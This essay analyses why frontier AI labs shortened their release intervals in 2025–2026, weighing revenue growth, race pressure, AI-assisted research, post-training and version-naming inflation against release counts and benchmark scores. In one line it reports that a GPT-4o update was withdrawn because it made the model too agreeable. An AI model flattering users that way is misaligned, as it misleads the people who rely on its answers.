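Shops use the same formula to decide how often to restock. If an update costs $20 million and *k* is $20,000, the best interval is about 45 days. If the market becomes four times as large and *k* rises with it to $80,000, the best interval falls to 22 days. Even if the cost of an update also doubles to $40 million, the best interval still falls, to about 32 days. The best interval depends on the cost of an update relative to the revenue at stake, which is also why Zhang and colleagues measured release costs as a share of the market's annual revenue.

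Frontier AI revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If training compute kept to Epoch's earlier trend of four- to fivefold growth a year, it outgrew revenue in 2024, roughly matched it in 2025 and fell behind in 2026. Training compute normally gets cheaper per unit over time, which would make the comparison more favorable, but Todd thinks compute prices may recently have been rising.

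Todd's growth rates imply that Anthropic's revenue rose about fourteenfold between mid-2024 and the end of March 2026. If *k* rose in proportion and the cost of a release stayed the same, the best interval under the formula would be 3.8 times shorter. Anthropic's average interval in 2024 was 116 days, so the formula predicts 31 days for early 2026, and Segreto's figure is 29. If the cost of a release instead tripled, the prediction is 53 days.

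This close match shouldn't be taken too seriously. Todd's figures describe the whole field, while Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that, and nobody outside the company knows how much its release costs changed. For OpenAI, the same calculation predicts a fall from 103 days to 27, a shorter interval than any count of its main releases in early 2026 gives. Still, the calculation shows that revenue growth alone was large enough to produce a speedup of about the right size, without any technical change that made updates cheaper.

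The formula also shows why cost and competition are hard to separate. A lab loses profit by being behind partly because customers can go to a rival, so *k* depends partly on race pressure. More competition and lower costs therefore both shorten the interval. Comparing labs that faced similar rivals but whose revenues grew at different rates could separate the two effects. If the cost explanation is right, the labs with the fastest revenue growth should have shortened their intervals most.

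### Mollick's prediction

Updates could become much cheaper if AI did most of the work of building them. On June 19, Mollick (2026) argued that if AI self-improvement is possible "even in a very limited way", we should expect labs to release models and the products built around them at an increasing rate. He thought this was already happening, but only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

SwiftAlerts checked the claim the next day by counting major releases from five labs since the start of 2023. It looked at whether each lab's total over the latest four quarters had been rising. Anthropic's had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's had been flat until a burst of releases in spring 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's had fallen to zero.

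The results depend on what counts as a major release. SwiftAlerts excluded point releases so that labs would not get credit for inflated version numbers, but it included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are point releases by most definitions. Anthropic launched nine models between August 2025 and the date of the chart, including its smaller Sonnet and Haiku lines, but SwiftAlerts counted six. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, a much broader list that includes small and specialized models, gives a different order.

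| Developer | SwiftAlerts, year to June 2026 | LMMarketCap, 180 days to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 32 |
| Google | 4 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 9 |

*Releases in each count.*

The zero for Meta, like the gap in Segreto's count, depends on treating Llama 4 as Meta's last frontier model. LMMarketCap lists nine Meta releases, including Muse Spark, but most of the list's 180-day period falls after SwiftAlerts made its chart, and it includes models regardless of capability. The list shows that Meta was releasing models again by the autumn, which weakens the idea that it was permanently left behind, but it can't show that the June figure was wrong.

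The sample is also small, since the five yearly rates add up to only 17 releases, and OpenAI and Google differ by one. Mollick made his claim because he had already seen the pattern, so finding it in the same months of data is a useful check on his description but not a test of his prediction. Releases after June 2026 are a fairer test. Since then, Anthropic has continued to speed up, and so has OpenAI by some counts, but Meta's return fits the prediction less well.

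### How much of the research AI does

Both labs have published measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic released its figures on September 17 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was (IT之家).

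The ratings use a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but did none with full autonomy. 新智元 reports that the share Claude led was under 1 percent in February, 12 percent in May and 22 percent in July.

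By mid-August, according to OpenAI, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power, so the agents may not account for most of the increase.

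In its November update, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen notes that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. A lab that wants to release more often needs both kinds of work, so the tasks agents do poorly will limit how much the whole process speeds up, as Amdahl's law describes.

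The dates don't fit very well with 新智元's claim that Anthropic's index explains why releases have become more frequent. Anthropic's average release interval halved in 2025, yet Claude still led less than 1 percent of the company's research in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the company's own evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because other evidence indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. OpenAI's interval also halved in 2025, well before its agents worked as many hours as its staff.

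AI that assists people without leading the work could have had an effect earlier. Anthropic's engineers started producing more code each in 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey of AI use estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. If both estimates are right, their work became about 1.5 times as valuable over that year. That would help speed up releases, but not enough to halve the interval between them. The true gain may be smaller, since METR's own staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate such effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

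### Money, staff or a decision to ship more often

SwiftAlerts acknowledged that its chart would look the same if Anthropic and OpenAI had raised more money, managed their work better or decided to release more often. A few observations already help us choose between these explanations.

Money alone does not explain the difference between labs well. Google and Meta can draw on enormous businesses, yet in June neither showed the steady acceleration of the two smaller companies. Revenue from selling access to models may matter more than total wealth, because it rises with the quality of the latest version. Comparing each lab's release dates with its model revenue and, separately, with its research budget could test this.

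The evidence on staff is weaker still. SwiftAlerts noted that Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, had just joined OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Both moves came in the week of June 19, after most of the acceleration, so they cannot have caused the shorter intervals of 2025, though they may be a result of the labs' success. Data on the number of researchers working on each release would be a better test.

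SwiftAlerts also suggested that more efficient training had contributed, citing FlashAttention-4, software that speeds up one of the main calculations in a language model. Other labs can use it too. An efficiency gain available to everyone could explain why the whole industry sped up, but not why two labs sped up more than the rest.

AI-assisted research should increase the total progress made in a year, whereas releasing models more often only divides the same progress into smaller steps. More computing power and more human researchers would also increase the total, so METR (2026) cautions that anyone who credits AI with faster progress has to estimate those contributions too. Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

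Mollick's prediction covers both products and models, so comparing the two is another way to test it. Software built around a model needs much less training compute than the model itself, so AI that writes code should speed up product releases first and by more. If a lab's product and model releases sped up at the same time and by the same amount, a change in management or release policy would be a more likely cause than AI coding.

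Timing could provide the strongest evidence. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter between February and August 2026. A model that takes six months to develop reflects how the lab worked over those six months, so most of the effect on new generations should appear in late 2026 and 2027, although updates that need only post-training could show it sooner. If Anthropic's release intervals stay near their present length while Claude's share of the research keeps growing, Mollick's explanation will look much weaker.

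*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outside observers who infer the level of automation from indirect signals will be far less reliable than labs that track it themselves. Release dates are one of those indirect signals. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the staff hours and computing power that went into each version since 2024, outsiders could see directly whether updates now take fewer resources.

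## The case that more updates now get a version number

A developer can seem to release models more often just by giving version numbers to more of its updates. Most counts of releases include an improved model if the developer calls it 4.1, but not if it keeps the old name. The recorded time between releases could therefore shrink without any change in the developer's work.

People who complain that new versions barely differ from the old ones often mean that developers now release smaller improvements, which would be a change in practice and not just in naming. Either change would reduce the average gain from one version number to the next, so gains alone can't show which one happened. Counting all changes to the models, numbered or not, would be a better test. The count would stay level if only the naming had changed and rise if developers were shipping more often.

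### Updates that kept the old name

Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT six times without renaming it. Digital Trends (2024) reported that OpenAI called the first update an improvement, not a new frontier model, but declined to specify what had changed. OpenAI wrote in its notes that it was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

Some of the six updates were substantial. The January 2025 update moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and raised its scores in mathematics and science. The March update put it in second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, found it frustrating that the release notes for such a significant upgrade were a single tweet.

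Anthropic did the same with a larger improvement. In October 2024 it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model of the same name. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 33.4 to 49.0 percent, according to Towards AI's *TAI #123; Strong Upgrade to Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku 3.5* (2024). Users began calling the new model "Claude 3.6", and Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic therefore skipped that number for its next release.

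### Why GPT-5.1 got a number

OpenAI announced a different practice in November 2025. In a note at the end of *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the company explained that the new number reflected "meaningful improvements" within the GPT-5 generation, and that future iterative upgrades to GPT-5 would follow the same pattern.

GPT-5.1's improvements over GPT-5 hardly register on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The scale sets the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, plus or minus about one point. OpenAI's announcement mostly described a warmer tone and clearer explanations, which the index doesn't measure, but also reported better results in mathematics and coding.

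The October 2024 Sonnet scored 134.3, a gain of more than four points, but kept the same version number. (Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* gives 133, from a later version of the index.) Under OpenAI's newer practice, it would surely have been called Claude 3.6.

OpenAI still makes some updates without a new version number. It updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May without changing their names. Releasebot's copy of the notices shows that in October it also made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users under the same name. These updates mostly changed style. But GPT-5.3 Instant got a new number for a release about tone and conversational flow, so it is unclear how OpenAI decides which updates get one.

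Numbering updates can help users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after four days because it made the model too agreeable, and ChatGPT users had no version number from which to learn that the model had changed. When GPT-5.1 came out, paying users could go back to GPT-5 for three months and compare the two. If more version numbers let customers see what changed and keep the old version for a while, the practice looks more like maturity than inflation, even though it makes release counts misleading.

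### Counting every change

The table gives a rough count of all the changes to ChatGPT's general text models, based on OpenAI's release notes plus a few launches missing from them. It counts a family of models launched on one day as one change, and leaves out coding models, open-weight models and adjustments to a model's instructions or thinking time.

| | August 2024 to July 2025 | August 2025 to July 2026 |
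|---|---|---|
| Changes with a new name or number | 6 | 9 |
| Changes under the old name | 8 | 4 |
| All changes | 14 | 13 |
| Average days between new names | 61 | 41 |
| Average days between all changes | 26 | 28 |

*Recorded changes to general text models in ChatGPT.*

OpenAI introduced new names 50 percent more often in the second year, cutting the average interval between them by about a third, but recorded changes overall did not become more frequent. Adding the four coding models in the notes raises the second year's total of new names to 17, so the result depends somewhat on which models are counted, but new names still increased much faster than changes did. However, if the notes omit major launches such as GPT-5.2, they may also omit small updates, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they omitted more of them in one year than in the other.

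Google's cheaper Flash line is a clearer example. Epoch AI lists four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash between April and September 2025, all numbered 2.5. In 2026 Google gave each new version its own number: 3.5 in May, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 in September. Version 3.6 scored slightly lower on the index than 3.5.

From April 17 to December 17, 2025, when Gemini 3 Flash came out, Google changed the Flash model four times, or once every 61 days. From then until the release of 3.8 on September 2, 2026, it again changed the model four times, or once every 65 days. Only one of the changes in the first period came with a new version number, while all four in the second did. Although some of the 2025 versions were previews, which customers expect a company to replace, and the last two gaps were only 23 and 20 days, most of the apparent acceleration in Flash releases comes from the numbering.

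Naming explains less of the speedup at Anthropic. Segreto's average gap of 116 days for 2024 matches the release dates of Claude 3 and the two Sonnets (March 4, June 20 and October 22), so the count seems to have included the October model even though it kept its old name. The fall from 116 days to 29 can't be due to leaving that model out. Counting only new version numbers would have made the speedup look larger, because 249 days passed between Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

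DeepSeek still uses the older naming style. Its official V4-Pro of August 2026 scored 155.2, six points above the April preview, but the only change to the name was a date at the end. OpenAI or Google would probably have given an improvement of that size at least one new version number.

### How much each release adds

Epoch AI provides the best single estimate of frontier progress. Using data from September 1, 2026, it found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

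At 14 points a year, the expected gain over one release interval is

gain = 14 × (interval in days / 365)

Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 55 days in 2025 to 29 days in the first half of 2026, so the expected gain per release fell from about 2.1 points to 1.1.

That slope describes the best model from any company, but one lab can advance faster or slower than the frontier. Anthropic's own scores are a more direct measure, so the table shows how much its best score rose from one period to the next, divided by the number of releases.

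| | 2024, after Claude 3 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's best score | 7.8 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Releases | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Rise per release | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

*Worked out from Epoch AI's scores, with models released on one day counted together.*

Anthropic's steps did shrink, but by less than its intervals. Including the gap over New Year, the average interval between releases fell from 118 days in 2024 to 36 in early 2026, a factor of 3.2. Steps shrank by a factor of 1.9 and Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.7, which multiply to about 3.2. On these figures, smaller steps account for only about half of the speedup in releases.

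The split depends heavily on Claude Fable 5, which belongs to a new and more capable line. Without it, Anthropic gained about 1.6 points per release in early 2026, its yearly gain was hardly faster than in 2024, and smaller steps would explain almost the whole speedup. Whether to include Fable 5 is debatable. It was a real advance, but a customer who stayed with Opus or Sonnet would have seen mostly the smaller steps.

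By contrast, OpenAI's main releases have not brought smaller gains since 2025, and the interval between them has hardly changed. The three in 2024 added about five points each, largely because the second and third introduced reasoning. The seven in 2025 added an average of 1.5 points each, and the four from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 added an average of 1.9.

The score gain from one release to the next is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Epoch's 90 percent range for a typical recent model is three to six points wide, which is more than most of the gains. Claude Opus 4.7 scored one point above Opus 4.6 after 70 days, and Opus 5 scored nearly four above Opus 4.8 after 57. Averages over several releases are more reliable, although they still depend on which benchmarks go into the index.

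### Did progress speed up, or only the releases?

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. A lab that releases monthly makes public many improvements that a lab on a yearly schedule would keep internal until launch day. An analyst who fits a trend to the released models might therefore mistake more frequent releases for faster research.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four capability measures, then tested how well the curves predicted the capabilities of later models. It repeated the analysis with the data prepared in different ways. One version drew straight lines between successive record-holders and used the line's value for every day, so that a busy month of launches would count no more than a quiet one.

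The main conclusions held in every version. Three of the four measures had accelerated, and two straight lines described the trend best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Faster progress therefore probably explains part of the shortening in release intervals since 2024, a part that smaller steps and extra version numbers can't explain.

But the three measures that accelerated lean toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers during training. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Still, someone who uses AI for writing or advice may be right to feel that recent versions differ less than the index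 suggests.

### A small step that felt large

Claude Opus 4.1 shows how much the measured improvement between versions depends on who does the measuring. It improved on Opus 4 in Anthropic's own tests.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 39.2 | 43.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 79.6 | 80.9 |
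| School mathematics (AIME 2025) | 75.5 | 78.0 |
| Airline customer service (TAU-bench) | 59.6 | 56.0 |

*Scores in percent.*

Simon Willison, who set the two models' scores side by side, thought a 0.1 increase in the version number was accurate. Windsurf, in a comment Anthropic quoted in its announcement, compared the improvement to the jump from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, which suggests a larger gain. But on the index, the change to a new whole number brought the smaller improvement. Sonnet 4 scored only half a point higher than Sonnet 3.7, while Opus 4.1 scored 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.

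Mowshowitz collected early reactions in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*. Some programmers found it much better, one noticed no difference, and the person behind WeirdML measured no improvement. He concluded that Anthropic had named the model correctly, but that it probably helped with coding more than the scores indicated.

Anthropic also had a formal definition of a small step. Its safety policy required a full new evaluation if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully evaluated, meaning an advance equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, although Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. A lab with such a rule can release several numbered versions between mandatory evaluations, which gives it a reason unrelated to marketing to keep steps small.

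### Large steps and new record-holders

Counting only the models that set a new record also avoids the naming problem. In Epoch AI's data, six models took the overall lead in 2024, seven in 2025, and four in the first eight months of 2026, which is the same yearly rate as in 2024. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro each took the lead by less than half a point, and o3-pro was the same underlying model as o3, run for longer on each question. Without those two, the 2025 count is five.

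OpenAI and Anthropic together released a flagship model every 55 days in 2024 and every 16 days in early 2026. The share of these flagships that set a record fell from more than half in 2024 to less than half by 2026.

Keenable's average of the last five gaps between record-holders fell much more steeply during 2025, from 147 days to 16. The same calculation on Epoch's data gives 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 41 by mid-2026. Epoch's gentler decline is the better guide because Keenable relied on a different index and generated its report automatically.

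In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis and found that the major labs had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with no upward trend. Frontier gains of at least three points came a median of 3.5 months apart, with smaller gains in between.

His claim about large steps is plausible. At Epoch's rate, the frontier takes about 2.6 months to rise three points, although points on the two indexes are not equivalent. But his sample covers only nine and a half months, so it can contain at most three gaps if the median is 3.5 months.

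Tunguz's claim of a flat release rate is more doubtful. Epoch AI lists 26 models from November 2025 to March 2026, or about five a month, and 36 from April to July, or nine a month. Epoch includes only models with enough benchmark results, so the rise may partly reflect more testing. Tunguz's data also begin after OpenAI and Anthropic had halved the time between their releases. A flat rate since then would support Segreto's idea of a change that could happen only once, but it would not be evidence against the 2025 speedup.

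When a chart of the two leaders' releases spread online in September 2026, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted a new model every day by early 2027, 新智元 reports. If the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, daily releases would add an average of 0.04 points each. A few could be important, but most would have to be variants, cheaper versions or minor updates.

### "Release inflation" in the Chinese press

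Chinese commentators have a phrase for the same suspicion, "release inflation" (发布膨胀). In 钛媒体's *从"交卷"到"交差"，大模型撞上"发布膨胀"*, published on November 24, 2026, 夏琦 argued that launches have become a performance target that companies meet on schedule. Her main example was Google, which released Gemini 4 Argon in late September, Carbon in October, and Hydrogen and Neon in November. Users joked that Google was trying to complete the periodic table. She also thought launch demonstrations had become interchangeable and users noticed upgrades less and less.

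All four models in the Gemini example are Gemini 4, so they count as one release by number and four by name. With OpenAI, counting by number can instead give too many releases. According to 钛媒体, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, stopped over safety and alignment concerns, worked on the model for another month and released it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers therefore received one update after GPT-6 Astra, although the numbering implies two.

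The essay treats frequent new version numbers, small gains and launches meant to impress investors as the same thing. GPT-6.2 Astra is a poor example of a small gain, since the essay reports that it was the first model to score 100 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, at a price 20 percent below its predecessor's.

钟 (2026), in *大模型按月发布之后，"选哪个模型"成了开发者的常驻成本*, better explains why a company would want more version numbers. Labs that charge for use gain from frequent launches because each one attracts developers' attention and puts the lab in the monthly rankings again. IT之家 reports that Zhen Lu, who runs the computing company Runpod, made a similar complaint to CNBC, saying there was too much froth and companies had to keep making noise. An unnamed update gets no headline and no new line in a ranking. This motive depends on rivals competing for the same attention, so naming inflation may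 be partly due to the race.

### How much of the speedup is naming

Naming explains most of the apparent acceleration in Google's Flash line and, if OpenAI's release notes are reasonably complete, possibly much of OpenAI's since 2024. It explains little of Anthropic's, where the real changes were smaller steps and, if Fable 5 counts, faster progress.

Smaller gains per version don't by themselves show whether a lab is releasing improvements sooner or only numbering more of them. Suppose a lab used to make twelve small improvements a year and numbered three of them. If it now numbers all twelve, the average gain per number falls to a quarter of what it was, though the lab is working exactly as before. If it instead used to save its improvements for three large releases and now ships each when it is ready, the average gain falls by the same amount, but customers get most improvements months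 earlier. The GPT-4o updates fit the first case, and Krieger's remark that Anthropic had been too focused on big upgrades fits the second.

A complete record of changes to the weights would show whether models are being updated more often or more of the updates are getting version numbers, but outsiders can't compile one. A product name can cover several models, as when Anthropic passed some requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. Researchers often don't know exactly which model they tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* found that only 7 of 40 studies identified a dated version or anything as precise. In autumn 2026 OpenAI added an entry to its API changelog stating that the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". Those updates will change the model that customers use, but a count of version numbers will miss them.

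## How the explanations combine and what each one predicts

Sam Altman's remark that everyone was iterating faster is compatible with Ahmed Abbasi's view, also reported by IT之家, that developers are fighting for a share of their customers' budgets. Altman describes how the labs now work, and Abbasi explains why they would want to hurry.

### What enables a release, what motivates it and what labels it

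To release a new numbered version, a lab must have a better model that it can afford to ship, prefer shipping it now to waiting, and decide that the change deserves a new number. Continuous post-training and cheaper updates explain why labs can release often, while competition and iterative deployment explain why they would want to. Version-naming inflation bears only on the decision to give a change a new number.

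Proof that updates had become cheaper would therefore not be evidence against race pressure. Competition and iterative deployment are closer to being alternatives, since either could be a lab's reason for releasing models more often, but a lab can have both reasons.

Ability and motive also affect each other over time. DeepSeek expanded its post-training to catch up with closed models, so competition helped build the process that now lets it release frequent updates. In Zhang and colleagues' release game, the ability to release cheaply speeds up competition. When a release costs 4 to 6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each firm takes five or six months to respond to its rival's launch, and the lead changes two or three times a year. When a release costs 0.4 percent, each firm responds after one month and the lead changes twelve times a year. The second case would look like a much fiercer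 race, even though customers are equally willing to switch in both and only the cost of releasing has changed.

By the autumn of 2026, what OpenAI could build may no longer have limited how fast it released models. 新智元 reports that before the company's developer conference in September, Altman said it had too much to release, for the first time he could remember. He was referring to products as well as models, but a lab with more finished work than launch dates is choosing how fast to release it.

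Price cuts also involve both ability and motive. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) presented the launches as part of a price war. OpenAI had halved its price and Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus line by 40 percent. Lower running costs could have made those cuts affordable, while the threat of losing customers made them worthwhile.

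### The counterfactual that defines race pressure

Measuring race pressure on a lab requires knowing how often it would release, with the same tools, if its rivals were slower. Suppose a lab releases twelve times a year and would release nine times if its rivals slowed down. Race pressure then accounts for three releases a year. Suppose also that without rivals the lab would never have built its fast pipeline and would release only five times a year. Competition has then added seven releases a year in total, but four of those come from tools the lab would keep using if the race ended. Holding the tools constant excludes those four, so the measure counts only the releases that a slowdown would remove.

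A lab with nothing to fear would still release regularly. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a firm whose rivals stand still. Let Δ (delta) be the lead of the firm's best internal model over its public one, and *G*(Δ) the extra yearly profit from releasing it. The firm waits until

*g* × *G*′(Δ) = *r* × [*G*(Δ) − *rF*]

Here *g* is the yearly growth of the firm's capability, *G*′ is how fast the extra profit rises as the lead grows, *r* is the discount rate and *F* is the cost of a release. The left side is how much waiting adds to the gain, and the right side is how much the firm loses by postponing the gain. The firm doesn't ship a tiny improvement because it would attract few customers, and it doesn't wait forever because a very large improvement attracts hardly more customers than a large one. A higher release cost makes the firm wait for a larger lead, which lengthens the interval between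 releases.

Older research on other industries reaches a similar result. *The Optimal Pace of Product Updates* (Druehl, Schmidt and Souza, 2004) models a monopolist that replaces its product at fixed intervals, much as Intel introduced a new processor generation every three or four years. The paper tests 2,187 combinations of costs, market growth and customer behavior. Changes in the development-cost curve that altered the cost by only about 10 percent could change the best pace by more than 50 percent. This favors the cost explanation, but profit margins in the model also decline after each launch, and a faster decline leads to faster updates. Rivals are one reason margins decline, so the model may include some effects of competition even though it has only one firm.

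Competition may even slow a company down. Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* that processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster without competition from AMD, although higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to improve them to persuade customers to replace the ones they own. An AI lab that charges per use has much less of this incentive.

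In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, Gordon and Goettler (2010) found that competition does speed up innovation if customers care enough about quality and are not very sensitive to price. OpenRouter's customers seem to fit that description. They react strongly to capability, but Zhang and colleagues' main estimate is that a 1 percent higher price reduces a typical version's share by only about 0.7 percent. Their other estimates of price sensitivity are up to about three times as high, so the comparison is rough, but it still makes positive race pressure on AI labs more likely.

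### Dividing the speedup between competition and cost

Zhang and colleagues' game makes it possible to attempt the comparison with numbers. The cartel stands in for a market without race pressure.

| | Release costs 4% of annual market revenue | Release costs 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 1.3 | 4 |
| Competing firms | 1.5 | 6 |

*Releases per firm per year in the game of Zhang and colleagues.*

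The rate rises by 4.7 releases a year from the slowest case to the fastest. If competition increases first, it adds only 0.2, from 1.3 to 1.5, and the lower cost adds the other 4.5. If the cost falls first, that adds 2.7, from 1.3 to 4, and competition then adds 2.0. Neither order is more correct, so a fair split averages the results from both.

| | Added first | Added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
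| Competition | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Lower cost | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

*Contribution to the rise of 4.7 releases a year.*

On average, competition accounts for a little under a quarter of the rise, and cost accounts for the rest. Zhang and colleagues published the four rates, but this split is a new calculation based on a simplified model of two identical firms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same kind of average for a different question. In his model, three labs share the risk of a catastrophe. They get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule. They hurry because arriving early wins a prize and because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common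 rule. Removing it after the labs stop ignoring that danger closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and with a 25 percent chance the average drops to 44 percent. The model is about the speed of research, so it can't be used to check the split for releases, but in both cases a single percentage can't show that the two forces multiply each other.

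Of the choices that affect the result for releases, the starting point matters most, because no cartel existed in 2024. If the labs were competing just as hard then as now and only the cost changed, their rate rose from 1.5 to 6 releases a year, an increase of 4.5. A cartel facing the same fall in cost would have increased its rate by 2.7. The remaining 1.8, or 40 percent of the increase, would not have happened without competition, even though competition never intensified.

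The division between the two causes also depends on how far the cost fell. A tenfold fall is plausible because cost here is measured relative to revenue. If revenue rose fourteenfold, as Todd's growth rates imply, the relative cost would have fallen by a factor of nearly five even if the dollar cost of a release tripled. But if the cost fell only from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, the same method would attribute 1.5 of the added releases to each cause. For costs between 1 and 3 percent, a range that may well include the real costs, the game has no stable result to divide.

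The firms in the game can also release only at whole-month intervals. At a cost of 0.4 percent, the cartel releases every three months and the competitors every two, a difference of 2.0 releases a year. If those intervals are rounded to the nearest month, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 4.6.

Research in the game also advances at a fixed rate. If rivalry makes labs invest more in research, better models arrive sooner and competition explains more of the faster pace. A cartel differs somewhat from a slow rival, because a firm can still take customers from a slow rival.

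### What each explanation predicts

The game has nothing to say about iterative deployment or naming. Comparing all five explanations requires observations on which they disagree.

| | Competition | Iterative deployment | Continuous post-training | Cheaper updates | Version-naming inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per release | Smaller † | Small and even | Steady, if research is faster | Smaller † | Smaller † |
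| Regularity of intervals | Bunched around rivals' launches, or steady † | Longer after surprises | Irregular, as models become ready | Steady † | No change, if all updates count |
| Response when rivals slow down | Usually slower, sometimes faster | None † | None † | None † | Fewer numbers, same updates |
| Days of testing per version | Fewer † | As many as the step requires | Fewer † | Fewer † | Fewer † |
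| Failure rate after release | Higher | Similar, but milder failures | Lower † | No change | Lower † |
| Unnamed weight changes | Fewer † | Fewer † | More † | More † | Fewer † |
| Labs facing the same rivals | Similar pace | Differ by release policy | Differ by training method | Differ by revenue and cost | Differ only in numbered releases |

*A dagger marks a prediction that at least one other explanation in the row shares.*

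A shrinking gain per release is weak evidence for any particular cause. Competition and lower costs both lead a lab to release before it has built up a large improvement, and naming inflation produces the same visible pattern. A steady gain per release at shorter intervals would be more informative, because it requires faster research.

Steady release intervals do not rule out race pressure. *New-Product Strategy and Industry Clockspeed* models a firm that faces both competitors and uncertain demand, and finds that launching on a fixed schedule works nearly as well as choosing the best moment each time. A lab could therefore choose a short interval because of its rivals and then keep to it. Irregular release dates point to competition only if they shift with rivals' launches.

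Four of the five explanations predict fewer days of testing. A rushed lab skips tests, a lab with better tools runs the same tests faster, and small updates need fewer tests. Which tests the lab ran and how it responded when a model failed matter more than how long the testing took.

A lab's failure rate depends on what its failures are divided by. Suppose a lab makes four numbered releases a year and two of them go seriously wrong. If it starts numbering eight minor updates as well, its failure rate per release falls from one in two to one in six, even though it has as many failures as before. Measuring failures per year or per million users would avoid this problem.

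### When a rival slows down

Only competition and, to a lesser extent, naming inflation predict any change in a lab's releases when its rivals slow down, and the direction of that change is uncertain. *Optimal Product Launch Times in a Duopoly* (Savin and Terwiesch, 2005) models two companies that are preparing competing products and can each lower their production costs by waiting. In the model, a company whose rival is delayed may do better to launch earlier than to use the extra time to cut costs. The model covers one product launch per company, so it is only a loose guide to labs that release every month.

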